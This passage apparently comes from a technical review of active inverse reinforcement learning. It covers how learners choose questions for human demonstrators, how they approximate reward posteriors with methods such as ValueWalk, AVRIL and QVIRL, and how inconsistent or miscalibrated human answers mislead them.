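Chosen environments did better than a single environment in all four tasks, but better than random ones only in the maze and Swimmer. The small differences in the other two tasks are within the margin of error. For some tasks, most of the benefit may come from having varied environments, however the learner picks them.

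The choice of environment can also make a question easier to answer. *CRED* (2026) designs environments for pairwise comparisons and reports that participants in a user study found its queries less mentally demanding and easier to judge.

### How much effort people need

Most of these experiments used simulated demonstrators, so the effort each answer takes was an assumption. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured it with 144 people, half on a simulated moon landing and half on image captions. In the landing task, participants flew the craft with a keyboard, gave a video a thumbs up or down, chose the better of two videos, or used a slider to select the best part of a video.

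Selecting the best part took the most mental effort and was the least usable, and the equivalent query also came last in the image task. Demonstrating and giving a thumbs up or down were the least demanding. The task in ARC is slightly different because the person marks every part of a run instead of finding the best one. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that one cut takes no more effort than one demonstrated action.

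Demonstrating can be much harder with a real robot. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, compared workload ratings from 12 people who chose between pairs of simulated movements with ratings from 12 others who guided a robot arm by hand. Average physical demand was 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for the comparisons and 24.2 for the demonstrations, but this difference was not statistically significant. Excluding physical demand narrowed the gap to 20.1 against 22.7. The comparisons clearly took less physical effort, but the study found no clear reduction in mental effort.

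Effort can be measured by time as well as by questionnaire. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares teaching by hand, joystick and gesture, also records how long each demonstration takes, because hesitation and extra corrections make it longer.

The wording of a request affects how much the learner gains from the demonstrator's effort. In the study with a real robot arm in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people gave demonstrations after a request with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. Only naming the feature improved the learned reward on average. The other two approaches made it slightly worse, even though participants always knew all the goals of the task.

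Merker and colleagues found that naming the feature also improved learning from comparisons and reduced the workload. But in their simulations where only one feature was unclear, the benefit peaked early and then declined. Answers about one feature alone don't show how much it matters relative to the others.

### Choosing the form of each query

A learner can also decide which form of query to use next. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) recommends starting with demonstrations, which give a rough idea of the whole reward, and then refining that idea with comparisons. The paper proves that this order provides at least as much information as any other when the learner chooses comparisons by information gain.

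In *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022), the learner chooses among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no ratings before every query by computing the expected information gain of each. In three of the four simulated tasks, it asked for a demonstration first and then mostly for comparisons. Repeated demonstrations from the same starting state were nearly identical, so they added little information.

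INQUIRE accounts for effort by dividing each query's information gain by the logarithm of its cost. When the researchers set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a rating, the learner asked for more ratings. But the logarithm weakens the effect of cost. A demonstration costs four times as much as a rating, yet the learner chooses it if it provides just 1.9 times as much information. This threshold also depends on the units, since multiplying every cost by ten lowers it to 1.35. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid both problems.

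The costs were only examples. Demonstrations had the highest cost in every task that allowed them, including a moon landing, where Koppol and colleagues had found demonstrating to be one of the least demanding ways to teach.

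## Computing the posterior between queries

Every answer changes the reward posterior, so the learner has to recompute it before choosing the next question. With a short list of candidate rewards this is quick, because the learner only has to reweight the list. When rewards vary continuously, the learner usually represents the posterior by a sample of reward functions. It can reweight these too, but reweighting eventually leaves too few plausible samples. If each answer rules out about half of the remaining rewards, only about one of 1,000 samples is left after ten answers, and the learner has to draw new ones.

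In their 2025 experiments, Bajgar and colleagues ran the sampling from scratch after every answer. Sampling took up nearly all of the computing time, which ranged from about 5 seconds per query on a 6×6 grid with three unknown rewards to about 5 minutes on a 10×10 grid with 100. Each run had 150 queries, so at 5 minutes per query a run takes more than 12 hours. A demonstrator who answers in a few seconds would spend nearly all of that time waiting.

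### Why sampling takes so long

The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the possible rewards in small steps:

1. It changes the current reward function slightly.
2. It solves the MDP for the new reward function to find the action values.
3. It uses those values to compute how likely the demonstrator's answers would be.
4. It moves to the new reward function or stays at the old one, with a probability that depends on how well each fits the answers and the prior.

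Step 2 takes most of the time. In 2009, Lopes and colleagues estimated that 100 states would require about 12,000 samples, each of which involves solving a separate MDP. Their local approximation, which sampled only near one well-fitting reward, required solving about 70 MDPs.

Scoring is usually fast because it reuses the action values from step 2, but Expected Myopic Gain requires a new plan for every imagined answer. Simulating whole trajectories also takes time. Even so, Bajgar and colleagues found in 2024 that inference took about three times as long as scoring, and they expected inference to be the main obstacle on larger grids.

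A sampler can avoid step 2 by working backwards. Finding action values from rewards requires planning, but finding rewards from action values takes only one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b)

ValueWalk, a sampler published in 2024 by Bajgar and three co-authors, therefore draws action values and converts them into rewards. The 10×10 experiment used ValueWalk, so its 5 minutes per query already include this saving.

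Planning takes even longer when the learner chooses among environments, because each one needs its own plan. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, the number of MDPs to solve is proportional to the number of environments times the number of rounds so far. With 100 mazes, that is on the order of 5,000 in the fiftieth round. Villin and colleagues choose environments by reusing policies their learner computed while estimating the reward. They also replace the reward posterior with a single estimate and a matrix that describes how precisely the data determine each combination of reward weights.

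The matrix depends on the estimate, which may be poor at first, so their learner spends the first third of its budget cycling through all the environments. This precaution was unnecessary in their tests. After 100 demonstrations from a varied set of environments, the worst regret across 1,000 new environments was 0.126 without the initial phase and 0.136 with it.

### What a query criterion needs from the posterior

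To identify the best question, any faster approximation of the posterior must still represent uncertainty about action values, because those values determine the demonstrator's answers. A method that gives only one estimate of them predicts the same answer probabilities under every candidate reward, so it assigns every question an information gain of zero.

The approximation must also represent how action values vary together. Suppose a state has two actions, and the learner's posterior for each action's value has a standard deviation of 3. If the two values are independent, the advantage of one action over the other has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.2. If they always rise and fall by the same amount, perhaps because both actions lead to the same unexplored area, the learner knows the advantage exactly. The demonstrator's choice depends only on the advantage, so asking about this state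 is useful only in the first case.

Uncertainty must also shrink in the right places. In the four-state example, Split has the highest information gain at first, 0.46 bits. If the demonstrator takes action 1 there, Split's information gain falls to 0.16 bits and Hazard's rises from 0.17 to 0.25, so the learner should ask about Hazard next. A learner whose posterior didn't change would keep asking about Split.

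An approximation can also drop a possibility. If it kept A and B but dropped C, Hazard's information gain and value-at-risk would both be zero, because A and B agree about Hazard. The learner would then never ask about Hazard, though the answer could reveal its mistake. This can easily happen when an approximation covers only the area around one well-fitting reward, as the 2009 method did.

Replacing a posterior that has separate peaks with a single-peaked one causes a milder error. Suppose one action has a reward of 2 and the other −2, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The advantage of the first action is then either +4 or −4, and one answer provides 0.87 bits of information at β = 1. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance peaks at 0, a value the advantage can't take, and using it lowers the estimate to 0.58 bits.

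### An approximation that stopped learning

Variational inference is the main alternative to MCMC for large problems. It takes a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and adjusts the parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible. Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar applied it to IRL in 2021 in a method called AVRIL. One neural network gives a mean and variance for each reward, and a second gives a single estimate of each action value. A penalty with an adjustable weight keeps the two networks roughly consistent.

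In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues reported that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were unreliable when they tried it for active querying. Their 2026 work on Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL) shows that this happens because AVRIL ties the rewards to one set of action values, which removes much of the uncertainty in the true posterior. In a 3×3 grid, AVRIL gave five of the nine rewards a standard deviation below 0.2, when the correct standard deviations were between 40 and 64.

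The result also depended heavily on the penalty's weight. Bajgar and colleagues used 0.2. At 0.5, the uncertainty about eight of the nine rewards almost disappeared, while at 0.1 the posterior went back to roughly the prior, as if the learner had seen no demonstrations. Both errors harm active querying. A learner with too little uncertainty has almost nothing to guide its questions, and one with too much may keep asking about what the demonstrator has already shown.

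### Uncertainty about action values

QVIRL, like ValueWalk, starts from action values, but it uses variational inference instead of sampling:

1. For each state and action, a neural network gives a mean and standard deviation for the action value. It also gives a short list of numbers, from which the method computes correlations between action values.
2. The subtraction formula turns the distribution over action values into one over rewards.
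3. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrator's actions likely while keeping the rewards close to the prior.

The method never has to solve an MDP for a sampled reward, but step 2 needs an approximation because the maximum of several normally distributed values is not normally distributed. QVIRL replaces the maximum's distribution with a normal distribution that has approximately the same mean and variance.

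The researchers compared QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 random 8×8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each, and used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference. If a method's uncertainty is accurate, its 90% intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time. The last column gives the true return of a policy planned with the mean reward, scaled so that 0 is random and 100 is optimal.

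| Method | Rewards inside the 90% interval | Action probabilities inside the 90% interval | Policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 91% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 91% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 73% | −22 |

AVRIL was still far too confident, even though the researchers chose its penalty weight by comparing its results with the reference posterior on separate grids, a comparison a user normally couldn't make.

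QVIRL was less accurate than ValueWalk about unlikely bad outcomes. When the researchers planned for the worst 10% of cases, the average return in those cases was 50 with QVIRL and 62 with ValueWalk. This could matter for ActiveVaR, which uses that part of the distribution to choose questions.

The grids also suited QVIRL because their prior was normal, and Bajgar and colleagues found in a small example that the posterior then stayed close to normal. A prior with one goal hidden in an unknown square would be harder, since the posterior could have a separate peak for each possible square. Active querying worked well with that kind of prior in 2009, so QVIRL may be least accurate in some of the tasks where choosing questions helps most.

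### Active querying with QVIRL

The first active test used the same kind of 8×8 grid, with a demonstrator whose β was 2. The learner started with one trajectory and chose starting squares for up to 30 more, each up to five steps long. It always chose the squares using Reward-EIG, so the test compared three ways of computing the posterior. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL did significantly worse and stopped improving after about 10 queries.

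AVRIL doesn't represent uncertainty about action values, so the researchers sampled rewards from its posterior and solved the MDP for each one. The missing action-value uncertainty therefore can't fully explain AVRIL's poor result. The distribution over rewards was also wrong, and the researchers conclude that it didn't change enough after each answer to help choose useful questions.

However, the test doesn't show how much of the damage came from bad questions, because AVRIL also learned poor policies from demonstrations it had not chosen (see the table). Researchers could separate the two effects by giving ValueWalk the answers to AVRIL's questions and measuring how good a policy it learned from them.

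The second test used Lunar Lander, where the state consists of the craft's position, speed, angle and rate of turn, and whether each leg is touching the ground. The demonstrator was a trained network that chose among four engine commands with β = 3. The learner started with one full landing. For each query, it chose one of 100 starting states and received the demonstrator's next 10 steps. Over 10 runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did substantially better than random querying.

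This is the clearest evidence that, outside small grids, a learner with a full reward posterior can benefit from choosing its questions. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL also works without known transition probabilities, because it estimates what follows an action from recorded or simulated transitions. These transitions need to include situations the demonstrator never visited. Otherwise, training doesn't adjust the uncertainty in those situations, which may be where the learner most needs to ask.

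QVIRL extends active querying to larger problems, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the wait between questions. Each training run for the grids and Lunar Lander took 2 to 15 minutes on one CPU core, so a learner that retrained from scratch after each answer would be no faster than ValueWalk was on the 10×10 grid. Training on two Atari games, which the researchers used only to test learning from fixed demonstrations, took about 90 minutes for one and 7 hours for the other on a GPU. *MAVRL* (2026) instead trains a network to produce an approximate posterior directly from several types of feedback, which could make updates faster.

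Asking several questions before each update would also reduce the waiting time. In the four-state example this loses little, because the best fixed pair of questions is worth nearly as much as two chosen one at a time. The loss could be larger when the best second question depends more strongly on the first answer.

### Finding questions among too many states

A learner can't score every state when states vary continuously. Dividing each of Lunar Lander's six continuous measurements into only ten levels would still give 4 million combinations, including the two leg contacts. In practice, the learner scores a limited set of candidate states and can ask only about those.

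The simplest method is to draw candidates at random, as Cohn, Durfee and Singh did in their driving test. If 1% of situations would make a useful question, 100 random candidates include at least one 63% of the time. If only 0.1% would, the chance falls below 10%, and a better criterion for choosing among the candidates can't help when none of them is useful.

For Lunar Lander, the researchers took the 100 candidates from the demonstrator's landings. These situations are realistic, but a skilled pilot rarely gets into serious trouble, so the set may contain few of the situations that follow the learner's mistakes. Adding situations from the learner's practice runs would help fill this gap. The demonstrator must also be able to start from the chosen situation. The researchers modified the simulator to allow this, but nobody can place a real spacecraft in mid-air at an exact speed and angle.

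Robots have the same problem when they choose among complete movements. Merker and colleagues generated a set of movements in a simulated kitchen with a cat and a stove, and their learner chose pairs of them for a person to compare. Few of the movements stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so few comparisons could teach the learner to balance the two. The researchers did all the learning offline and ran only the final movements on a real arm.

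*Robots That Know What to Ask* has the robot ask about a feature, such as the distance to a laptop, so it doesn't have to search for a situation to ask about. Each simulated movement of the robot's seven-jointed arm has 21 points, each described by 109 numbers, but the task has only four relevant features. To decide whether a feature varies enough to be unclear, the robot compares the demonstrations with simulated behaviour that either takes the feature into account or ignores it. It doesn't keep a full reward posterior.

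The robot considers every combination of features that the demonstrations might have left unclear. Four features have 16 combinations, eight have 256, and 20 have more than a million. When the researchers added four irrelevant features, they used a language model to remove the ones a typical person wouldn't care about. This keeps the calculation small, but if the language model removes a feature that matters to a particular user, the robot will never ask about it.

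In simulation, the robot started with 10 demonstrations and requested up to five more. It performed almost as well as a version that was given the unclear features in advance. The study with a real robot arm did not test whether the robot could detect unclear features, because the researchers made sure it always named the right one.

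## What happens when demonstrators answer inconsistently

A learner can compute its posterior exactly and still infer the wrong reward, because the posterior depends on an assumed model of how the demonstrator answers. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes, but only random ones that become rarer as more value is at stake. People also misread situations, get tired, change their minds and give short answers to complicated questions. The resulting answers do extra damage in active IRL because they also affect what the learner asks next.

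### Four assumptions behind the update

The update multiplies together one factor, P(a | s, R), for each answer, which is valid only under certain assumptions about the demonstrator.

The update assumes that the demonstrator has a single fixed reward, so every factor refers to the same R. Suppose someone prefers action 1 in Split when they are in a hurry and action 2 when they aren't. At β = 1, the first answer multiplies the odds against reward B by 7.4 and the second divides them by 7.4, which returns the posterior to where it started. The learner treats the change of preference as noise and may ask about Split again, although both answers were correct.

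The learner also assumes that β is known and constant. If a demonstrator's β falls from 2 to 1 as they get tired, an answer in Split should shift the odds by a factor of 7.4, but the learner still shifts them by a factor of 55.

Multiplying the factors assumes that errors are independent given the reward. Ten answers then count as ten separate pieces of evidence, even if one misunderstanding produced them all.

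Finally, using the same β everywhere assumes that the demonstrator is equally reliable in every state where the same amount is at stake. This can badly mislead the learner in Hazard. If C is the true reward, action 1 loses 8 there, and the formula gives it a probability of only 0.0003. If the demonstrator doesn't recognise the danger and takes action 1 once, the probability of C falls from 10% to 0.005%. The value-at-risk in Hazard is then 0, so ActiveVaR would not prioritise asking there again. Even if the learner did ask, the demonstrator would have to take action 2 six times in a row before the learner started avoiding action 1.

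The noise model that Melo and Lopes used is less sensitive to this mistake because it makes all errors equally likely, regardless of how much reward they lose. With an error rate of 10%, the same answer would leave C with a probability of 1.2%.

### The same wrong answer three times

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely but imply different best actions in one state. The learner models the demonstrator as choosing the better action 90% of the time. But the demonstrator has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle and gives the same wrong answer whenever the learner asks.

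| Wrong answers so far | Probability of the true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.14% |

The last figure is 0.1³ / (0.1³ + 0.9³) = 0.001 / 0.730. If people misread this state 10% of the time and always repeat the mistake, the second and third answers add no information. The true reward should then still have a probability of 10%.

The learner is also unlikely to discover the error. A fixed misperception produces consistent answers, which the learner treats as strong evidence, whereas contradictory answers would have kept it uncertain. The expected information gain from asking again falls from 0.53 bits before the first answer to about 0.003 bits after the third. Three correct answers in other states that distinguish the same two rewards would bring the probability of the true reward back to 50%, but the learner now expects to gain almost no information by asking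 for them.

### Assuming too few errors

The 2013 binary-search bound requires the learner to assume more errors than the demonstrator makes. Suppose the demonstrator takes the best of four actions with probability 0.91 and each wrong one with probability 0.03, but the learner assumes 0.97 and 0.01. The term that measures progress becomes

κ = 0.91 × 0.96/0.97 − 0.03 × 0.96/0.01 = 0.90 − 2.88 = −1.98

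The proof works only if κ is positive. If κ is negative, the upper bound on the probability of choosing the wrong reward grows with every answer, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Suppose the learner asks about a state where the true reward and a rival favour different actions, and it shifts the odds between them by a factor of 97 whenever the demonstrator takes one of those actions. In 91% of cases the demonstrator takes the right action, and the odds in favour of the rival fall by that factor. In 3% of cases the demonstrator takes the rival's action, and the odds rise by the same factor. In the other 6% they stay the same. On average, the odds are multiplied by 0.91/97 + 0.03 × 97 + 0.06 = 2.98, even though they fall in 91% of cases.

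If errors are independent, right answers are about 30 times as common as answers that favour this rival, so the learner will probably still find the true reward eventually. But after only a few questions, a single mistake can leave the learner confident in the wrong reward.

Assuming too many errors does much less harm than assuming too few. Suppose the learner assumes a probability of 0.2 for each wrong action, nearly seven times the true rate. For 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and a coherence of at most 0.5, the bound is then 94 answers, compared with 106 for an assumed probability of 0.05.

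### Why chosen questions may be harder to answer

Query criteria select situations that earlier answers have left unclear, and people may find many of these difficult too. In Brown and colleagues' highway test, ActiveVaR selected increasingly rare situations as demonstrations accumulated. Drivers have little practice in rare situations, so their answers may be less reliable than the learner assumes. Cui and Niekum also point out that people aren't used to working out the best action in a single state without its context.

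Other questions are hard because the options are nearly equal. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely, so the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but the person can't tell the two speeds apart. Volume removal, a popular criterion for choosing what to ask, leads to such questions, and the paper proves that it gives the highest possible score to a choice between identical movements. Predicted-action entropy got stuck in the jail for much the same reason.

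Close decisions are probably the smaller problem. The Boltzmann-rational formula gives mistakes a substantial probability when two options have similar values, so a learner with the right β gains little from the answer but isn't seriously misled. Unfamiliar situations are more dangerous because people may choose much worse options there, and the formula gives such choices almost no probability.

### How people answered a robot's questions

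Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, studied 18 people who taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a drink. The researchers wrote the robot's questions in advance and deliberately made some unusual, such as a request for a demonstration of adding salt that started high above the bowl. The study therefore shows how people respond to odd questions, but not how often a query criterion would choose such questions.

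Most participants gave a plain yes or no when the robot asked whether a movement was correct (17 of 18) or asked about a feature of the task (15 of 18). Some participants hadn't expected the robot to understand a longer answer. Some of the yes-or-no answers left out a condition. One participant said yes to a way of pouring cereal, then explained in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. If the robot asked this participant again with a full box, it would probably get the same yes and become more confident in a rule that fails when the box is half empty.

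The researchers suggest that robots should be able to interpret answers such as "sometimes". A few participants, none of them native English speakers, also had trouble understanding the questions about features, and the experimenter had to repeat the questions. Such errors may therefore depend more on the person and the wording than on the values of the options.

People may also refuse to answer. Cakmak and Thomaz report from earlier work that teachers sometimes ignored a robot's question, particularly if they thought it was a bad one. The usual update leaves out missing answers, so if someone skips a question because both actions seem equally good, the learner doesn't find this out and may ask again.

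In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), participants found a robot more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions, but they did not enjoy a constant stream of them. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* describes the proposed solution, which is to let the teacher decide when the robot may ask.

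### Who answered in the main experiments

In most active IRL experiments, a computer answered the questions.

| Experiment | Who answered | How they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Lopes and colleagues, 2009 | simulated demonstrator | the learner assumed almost perfect answers in the line world |
| Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011 | simulated demonstrator | always an optimal action in the puddle world |
| Melo and Lopes, 2013 | simulated demonstrator | an optimal action 90% of the time, and the learner knew this rate |
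| Šošić and colleagues, 2018 | simulated demonstrator | one particular optimal action 90% of the time |
| Cui and Niekum, 2018 | simulated critic | always correct in the main tests |
| Brown and colleagues, 2018 | simulated demonstrator; the researchers themselves on the highway | from known rewards in the simulations; by keyboard on the highway |
| Trinh and colleagues, 2022 | simulated demonstrator; 11 people | the people chose what to demonstrate |
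| Bajgar and colleagues, 2024 | simulated demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational, with β = 1 on the 7×7 grids |
| Bajgar and colleagues, 2025 | simulated demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational, with the β that the learner assumed |
| Bajgar and colleagues, 2026 | simulated demonstrator; a trained network in Lunar Lander | Boltzmann-rational, with β = 2 on the grids and 3 in Lunar Lander |
| *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 2026 | simulated demonstrator; 12 people | the people guided a real robot arm |
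| Merker and colleagues, 2026 | simulated users; 24 people | 12 compared pairs of movements and 12 guided a robot arm |

The simulated demonstrators either made no mistakes or made random ones, usually of the kind and frequency assumed in the learner's model of the demonstrator. These experiments can show that one criterion requires fewer answers than another when that model is right, but not whether the advantage remains when demonstrators have a fixed misperception or become less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

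The recent studies with people fill only part of this gap, because neither tested action or trajectory queries chosen using a full reward posterior. It is plausible that choosing questions this way causes more errors, but none of the experiments in the table compared people's error rates on chosen and random questions.

### When the learner misjudges reliability

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence about the effect of assuming a wrong β. The experiments used grids in which the colours of the squares determined the reward, and each learner considered 1,000 candidate rewards. Simulated people gave demonstrations, compared two runs, or chose when to stop a run. One learner always assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β from five answers about each of four known rewards. Both then received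 five answers about an unknown reward.

When the answers were very noisy, the learner that estimated β had much lower regret and did almost as well as one that knew the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this difference with short proofs. If the person never makes a mistake, no reward can make their answers more likely than the true reward does, whatever β the learner assumes. A low β makes the learner more cautious but doesn't favour a wrong reward. If the person makes a mistake that loses Δ in reward, the probability of that answer under the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ). For a loss of 2, this limit is 0.14 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 5.

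A low β is less safe when the learner also uses it to choose the form of its questions. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping a run and 10 for comparisons, but the default learner assumed 1 for all three, so it overestimated what it would learn from demonstrations and underestimated what it would learn from comparisons. Using the correct values to choose questions was particularly important in this case. In another case, where the default was too high for every form of feedback, the β used to interpret the answers had a significant effect.

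The best form of question can depend on β even when β is the same for every form. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations provided the most information at high β and comparisons at low β. A very unreliable demonstrator can take many uninformative actions, while a comparison limits the choice to two options selected by the learner. This finding weakens the advice in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* to begin with demonstrations.

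In another test of the method, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls were deliberately slippery to make demonstrating difficult. For each reward, the learner estimated β from the answers about the other four. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations and made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. The test used real human mistakes, but seven people in one grid world are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

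### Lowering or estimating β

The simplest remedy is to assume a less reliable demonstrator by lowering β. Cohn, Durfee and Singh suggest this when answers are noisy or when no candidate reward can explain them all. Cui and Niekum tested it by adding noise to the critiques in 8×8 grids. At 40% noise, lowering β from 100 improved the learner's policy. Brown and Niekum's bounds on regret were also more reliable with a lower β.

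A lower β can't fully correct for dependent errors. In the example with three identical wrong answers, the learner would have to assume an accuracy of about 68% instead of 90% to give the true reward the appropriate 10% probability. It would then learn much more slowly from independent answers.

Estimating β from the person's own answers is more precise, but action queries alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this problem by asking people to act according to a reward the learner already knows. They acknowledge that it may be hard to get someone to adopt an artificial goal. People may also answer ordinary calibration questions more reliably than the learner's later questions about rare situations.

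A single β also describes some biases poorly. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who cared too little about later rewards, estimating β reduced the learner's regret. But estimating β didn't help with simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β for these people varied from one reward to another, and at extreme levels of optimism no reward could explain their behaviour well.

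Cui and Niekum suggest setting β separately for each answer, according to how well it agrees with the others. This would relax the assumption that all answers are equally reliable, but the learner might give too little weight to a correct answer about a rare danger. Such an answer may be the only one of its kind and so look inconsistent.

### Repeating questions or making them easier

Repeating a question helps if errors are independent. If each answer is 90% accurate, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the demonstrator repeats the same misperception each time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, just like a single answer. Asking about a different state that distinguishes the same rewards is therefore safer than repeating the question. Adding context to a question may also make answers more accurate. Stephanie Rosenthal and her colleagues studied this in 2009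 by having a robot include information about the situation or its own uncertainty in its questions.

Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain instead of volume removal, because information gain favours questions that the person can answer confidently. In simulations and a study with a real robot, users found these questions easier, and the robot learned faster.

This works only if β is about right. Suppose that in the plate example, the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the preferred speed. At β = 1, choosing between 4.9 and 5.1 provides only 0.007 bits of information, while choosing between 2 and 8 provides about 0.76. At β = 50, both provide about 0.995 bits. The learner then ranks the two questions almost equally, even though the second is easier to answer, because such a high β implies that the person can reliably detect a tiny difference.

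Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "About Equal", which is more informative than forcing them to guess. Their learner gives each question a penalty and stops when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. The penalty can reflect how long the answer takes or how many similar questions the person has already seen, so this rule could also limit fatigue.

### Modelling attitudes to risk

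Some answers that look inconsistent follow a pattern that the reward alone can't explain. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and another contains 50 of each. Most people choose to draw from the second urn whether the $100 prize is for a red ball or a black one. No single estimate of the first urn's contents explains both choices, because red and black can't both have a probability below one half.

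Chen and colleagues assume that people consider a set of possible probabilities and prepare for the worst of them. If someone thinks the first urn could contain any mixture, its lowest expected prize is $0, while the second urn's is $50. The learner starts with every possible probability distribution and uses each demonstration to rule some out. The remaining distributions are an estimate of the set that the person considers.

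To choose a question, the learner considers events it could cause, such as a change in another car's behaviour, and predicts which distributions the next demonstration might rule out after each one. It favours events that would narrow the set of remaining distributions in a direction that earlier demonstrations have not covered. In experiments, choosing events this way made the estimate converge faster and vary less between runs.

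The method explains one kind of systematic behaviour, but it is very sensitive to ordinary mistakes because it treats every demonstration as optimal. One careless action can rule out distributions that the person does consider, and the learner can never restore them because later demonstrations can only shrink the set. The basic version also assumes that the learner already knows the costs and needs to find only the person's attitude to risk. A model with an unknown reward, an unknown attitude to risk and random errors would be more realistic, but many more combinations could then explain the same answer.

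### Asking several teachers

A learner with access to several people can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. The same information-gain formula works if each teacher has their own β. In Split, a teacher with β = 1 provides 0.46 bits, and one with β = 2 provides 0.84. Asking the first teacher provides more information for the same cost if their time costs less than about half as much as the second's.

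Asking several teachers also helps when each would repeat their own mistake every time. If each of three people independently has a 10% chance of misreading a given state, their majority answer is wrong in 2.8% of cases. But a misleading display could cause all three to make the same error. Teachers may also disagree because they want different things. A learner that assumes one shared reward would then treat their different preferences as noise, and asking more people would not resolve the disagreement.
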